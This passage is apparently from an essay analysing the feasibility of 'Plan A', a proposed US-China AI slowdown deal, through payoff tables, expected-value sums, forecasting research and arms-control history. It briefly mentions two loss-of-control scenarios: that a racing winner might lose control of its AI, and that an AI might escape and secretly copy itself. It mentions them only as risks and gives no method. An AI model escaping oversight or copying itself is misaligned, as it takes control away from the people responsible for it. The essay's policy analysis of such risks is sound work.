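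A deal that collapses can leave the world worse off than no deal, because companies keep building data centres while it lasts. Kokotajlo's rough guess, which he gave to Lawfare, is that AI research would go about three times as fast with ten times the compute, and about ten times as fast with a hundred times the compute. Suppose the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence would take a year with the chips that exist when a deal begins. The same step would take about four months if compute grew tenfold before the deal failed, and about five weeks if it grew a hundredfold.

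Five years of careful research on AIs as capable as human experts, done while the deal held, could easily be worth more than the eight months lost at the end, provided the lessons still apply to much stronger systems. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts growing compute while countries cooperate, but calls for measures in advance that would make compute easier to limit if they stop cooperating. Plan A's kill switches and foreign data centres are such measures, and they would be among the hardest parts of the plan to get adopted. A government that wanted an easier deal might be tempted to drop them, which would make the deal more dangerous if it failed.

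### Expecting too little

The harm from underrating feasibility is harder to see, because it is mostly things people didn't do. A common argument in Washington against regulating American companies is that Beijing will never agree. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that China hawks want nothing done at home until China is sure to do the same, and he thinks the order should be reversed.

China's own record also weakens the argument. Sheehan writes that over the past four years China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation. This suggests that a country can make its companies register and test their models and still stay close to the frontier, though it doesn't show that a strict limit on training would have little effect on innovation.

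Sheehan argues that without information about the other side's tests and guardrails, leaders in each country will assume that the other has given up on safety in order to win. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that if the two countries discuss AI only as a technological rivalry, they may miss one of the few areas where they could still cooperate.

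Pessimism about feasibility may do the most damage by leaving monitoring equipment unbuilt. *Introducing Plan A* says that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Suppose a disaster made both governments willing to accept limits for nine months. If engineers began work only after the disaster, that willingness would end before the technology was ready.

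The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made Washington and Moscow keener to finish the nuclear test ban they had been negotiating since 1958. But seismologists couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed on-site inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviets offered no more than three. In August 1963 they instead signed a partial ban that still allowed underground tests, and both countries went on to conduct more tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty. Better instruments might not have been enough to secure a complete ban, since Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy, but they would have left the negotiators with less to disagree about.

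### A forecast that makes both sides race

Pessimism about a rival can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose each government must choose between restraint and racing, and values the outcomes as follows on an invented scale.

| | The rival restrains itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice when

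4*p* > *p* + 2, so *p* > 2/3.

A government that sees a 50 per cent chance of its rival holding back expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If its rival makes the same forecast, both race and get 2 each, though each would have got 4 if both had held back. Each then sees the other racing and decides that its pessimism was correct. If both had put the chance at 70 per cent, both would have held back.

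This doesn't mean experts should exaggerate the chances, because a government that believed an optimistic forecast while its rival didn't would restrain itself alone and get 0. The estimate has to rise because of something both governments can see, such as limits a country has already put on its own companies. Inspections also help, because if they let a government notice cheating early and start racing again, the payoff for restraint alone might be 1 instead of 0, and the threshold would fall from two-thirds to one-half.

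Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back whatever the value of *p*. A government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so no forecast of the rival's behavior would change its decision, and the payoffs have to change instead. An agreement could change them with penalties that took 2 off the value of cheating. The value of racing alone could also fall if leaders came to believe that they wouldn't control what they had won.

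Much of the argument over a deal with China is about whether the payoff from racing alone is 3 or 5. Kokotajlo thinks the winner would probably lose control of its AI, which puts racing alone far below mutual restraint. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" puts it above. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) would presumably rank it above too, since *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* begins from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. Evidence that Beijing can be trusted won't persuade people who hold this view to support a deal.

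Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A before its release, criticises it on these grounds. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo thinks the project's writing about a race with China reinforces a harmful story, and that it would be better to deny that anyone can win. Zvi also dislikes the race framing, but expects officials to dismiss a scenario that ignores the distrust between the two countries. Each could be right about a different audience. People who already fear losing control need reassurance about the rival, but people who value winning at 5 need to hear Ngo's argument first.

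### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose a government has time to pursue one of two measures. A grand bargain would be worth 100 and appears to have a 10 per cent chance of success, while a modest step would be worth 10 and has a 50 per cent chance. The bargain then has an expected value of 10 and the step 5, so the government should try for the bargain. But if the bargain's true chance is 2 per cent, its expected value is only 2, and the government gives up 3 in expected value by choosing it over the step.

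Underestimating the bargain's chance of success does more damage in this example than overestimating it. A government that puts the chance at 2 per cent when it is really 10 will choose the modest step and lose 5 units of expected benefit. The two measures are equally good when the bargain has a 5 per cent chance, and the estimates in Plan A, which range from 3 to 15 per cent, fall on both sides of a threshold like this.

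The sums also leave out any harm a failed bargain might do. If failure did 6 units of harm, for instance because one side had already given up secrets, the bargain would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 6 = 4.6 even with a 10 per cent chance of success, and the modest step would be better. People who argue about whether Plan A has a 5 or a 10 per cent chance could put some of that effort into working out what would happen if it failed.

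The authors' estimates of the chance that Plan A is adopted and the chance that it survives ten years multiply to roughly 2 to 10 per cent. In August, Lawfare's host said Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate for adoption from 15 per cent to 18 per cent after the attack on Hugging Face. That change keeps the combined figure within the same range.

That product is a rough estimate of the chance that governments adopt the deal and that it keeps working for a decade. It isn't the chance that the world avoids disaster, because the deal could hold and still end in catastrophe, and the world might avoid disaster without it. A deal that broke down after seven years would count as a failure here, though those years might have been very valuable.

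Multiplying also treats the chance of survival as the same however the deal comes about. Governments would probably adopt Plan A only after a serious scare, and remembering it might make them keep to the deal. Or they might sign in such a hurry that the deal had more gaps than the survival estimate allows for.

A low product also doesn't settle whether to work on the plan. Someone deciding how to spend a year needs to know how much their work would change the odds. On the scale above, raising the grand bargain's chance from 4 to 5 per cent is worth 1, the same as raising the modest step's chance from 50 to 60 per cent.

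### Having a plan ready for a crisis

Supporters of unlikely plans often reply that a crisis can change the odds quickly. *Introducing Plan A* takes this defence from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change comes only in crises and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what happens next. Kokotajlo told the news site Axios, in a remark Zvi quotes, that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

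Waiting for the crisis is risky, though. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, one reply concedes that the plan "probably won't happen" but expects its chances to improve as AI affects more of life. The same reply warns that hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal begins when AI is already doing most of the research. Political will may therefore grow as the deal becomes less safe, and leaders could agree too late for the plan to work.

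Advance preparation has clearly succeeded at least once in arms control. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, researchers at Harvard were already studying what could happen to its nuclear weapons. Congressional leaders dropped a first proposal for American aid in mid-November because it was unpopular. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar then used the Harvard work to win over their colleagues, and within about two weeks the Senate approved up to $400 million by 86 votes to 8. The programme later helped take thousands of warheads out of service. But Moscow wanted the help, so the programme did not have to overcome a conflict of interest between the two countries.

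In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work. The proposal was detailed, fear of the bomb was real, and the Americans offered to give up their own bombs eventually. But they would have kept them until the controls were working, and Stalin, who was building his own, wanted them destroyed first. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Beijing might view an AI slowdown that begins with an American lead much as Stalin viewed the Baruch Plan.

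Rivals have also cooperated with hardly any preparation. MIRI's *The Coalition* compares the proposed halt to military coalitions between enemies. Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to fight together less than three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. They could act so quickly because they already had armies and factories. Governments that agreed to monitor each other's data centres tomorrow wouldn't have the equipment to do it. MIRI also asks how long such a coalition could last, since a halt might have to hold for decades.

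A crisis can also favour the wrong plan. Some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years, and the attacks of September 2001 gave them the chance, although Iraq was not involved. After a frightening AI accident, officials would have several existing plans to choose from, including a treaty, a government takeover of the companies, and sabotage of Chinese data centres.

Officials sometimes fail to use a good plan. Obama's staff wrote a 69-page playbook for dealing with new diseases, but the Trump administration made little use of it in 2020, and hospitals ran short of masks. Testing a plan doesn't help if the planners ignore the result. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway, in which the player commanding the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north and wrecked it. The planners decided that the real Americans wouldn't know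 the fleet was coming, and went ahead.

These cases support preparing things that several plans could use, such as monitoring devices, a register of chips, and officials who already know their counterparts. They give much less support to working out one complete future in detail and waiting for it to become popular. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, makes a good argument against this criticism in a comment that Zvi quotes. He says the plan is reasonably robust to partial or poor implementation, and that a worse version can develop into a better one. If he is right, much of the work on Plan A would still be useful to governments that wanted something smaller.

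### How well experts predict political change

The best-known study of political forecasting gives little reason to trust anyone's forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over about two decades. The experts did only slightly better than chance, and simple statistical rules were more accurate. For events about five years away, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance. Events they had called impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time, which is a reason to doubt claims that Washington or Beijing would never agree.

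Later results were more encouraging. In a tournament that a US intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's best forecasters did much better than chance year after year. They started with how often similar things had happened, broke large questions into smaller ones and updated their estimates often. But most of the questions were settled within about a year. This evidence suggests that a careful forecast of whether Congress will pass the FRONTIER Act next year is useful, but that a forecast that an AI treaty will still be working in 2039 is close to a guess.

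Sudden political change is especially hard to foresee because people hide what they think. In a 1990 poll, 76 per cent of East Germans said that the previous year's revolution had completely surprised them. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained that many people had kept their opposition to themselves until enough others showed theirs. American officials who privately fear AI may also be keeping quiet while the president calls the fear a hoax. But outsiders can't distinguish hidden support from no support, so Kuran's argument is a reason to be less certain of both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts.

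Kokotajlo has revised his own estimates considerably. After the Hugging Face attack, he also cut his estimate that the United States would keep racing from 30 to 20 per cent, according to Lawfare's host. He says his median date for transformative AI moved from 2027 to 2028, then to as late as 2030, and is now back at about 2028. Revising forecasts publicly is good practice, and the best forecasters in the tournament did it constantly. But if a single incident can change an estimate by a third, the difference between 15 and 18 per cent deserves little weight.

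Past agreements are a somewhat better starting point for judging how long a deal would survive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles about 31 and New START 15, while the United States left the Iran deal after less than three. Ratified treaties between the nuclear powers have thus tended to last longer than the ten years Plan A needs, so a 48 per cent risk of failure looks rather high.

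However, none of these treaties had to restrain a technology that changes as fast as AI, and they have ended badly in recent years. The United States left the missile treaty after Russia violated it, and both countries have since left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2024). Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year after it expired, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026).

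### Guarding against both errors

Governments can take small steps first and use them to learn whether larger ones are possible. Dave Friedman and Sheehan both recommend this, and Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus. The earlier example shows what the order can be worth. Suppose the grand bargain has a 2 per cent chance, which would rise to 8 per cent if the modest step succeeded. Trying the step first and then the bargain would be worth

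0.5 × (10 + 8) + 0.5 × 2 = 10,

compared with 2 for going straight to the bargain.

This works only if there is time for both. Sheehan admits that modest steps might not be enough and says that governments would then have to adapt quickly, but he doesn't explain how two governments that had spent years exchanging views would do so. *Additional research for Plan A* calls for detailed scenarios of plans that are less desirable than Plan A but easier to carry out, which could help by giving officials options between a hotline and a ten-year slowdown.

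Reversible concessions limit the harm from misplaced trust, so a sensible negotiator would offer rented computing power early and leave Plan A's full publication of research until late, if at all.

The 2015 Iran deal had a mechanism of this kind. Any participant could start a process that restored UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025 despite Russian and Chinese objections. By then Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits on enriching uranium, and sanctions couldn't remove what its engineers had learned. A government may be able to withdraw a concession but not undo what the other side has gained. Easy exits also make a deal less reassuring, because each government knows the other can leave too.

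Stating the conditions for action in advance helps against both errors, because it commits people to act when the evidence arrives and lets them wait in good faith until it does. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who doubts that superintelligence is near, promised to support some level of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10 per cent or unemployment above 20 per cent. The commenter would also support one in response to a grave security threat, such as an AI developing a biological weapon or escaping and secretly copying itself.

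Few sceptics are so specific, and it would be useful if senators and ministries were too. But the economic conditions could be met too late, because companies might automate AI research before the effects showed up in growth figures. The security condition is open to dispute, since the attack on Hugging Face seems to meet part of it but a determined sceptic could still say that the rest was missing.

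A technical threshold leaves less to argue about. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a proposal for a shared threshold somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ training operations. Models above it would count as the most powerful systems if they were also much more capable than earlier ones. The article identifies testing before release as the strongest point of agreement between the two countries. Governments would have to revise the threshold as algorithms improved. Once they had agreed on a threshold for testing, they could later use it for a stricter limit without having to argue about it during a crisis.

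Forecasts would be more useful if they estimated adoption, implementation and survival separately. Suppose two experts both give a measure about an 8 per cent chance overall. One puts adoption at 10 per cent, and implementation and survival at 90 per cent each. The other puts adoption at 60 per cent, implementation at 30 and survival at 45. The first expert should work on persuading leaders and the second on designing inspections, but their overall forecasts don't show that they disagree.

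Separate estimates also replace a distant question with nearer-term ones, which forecasters have shown some skill at answering. For the incident channel, a forecaster could publish separate probabilities that both governments will name staff for it by June 2027, that either will send a real warning through it by the end of that year, and that both will still answer it after the next American president takes office in January 2029.
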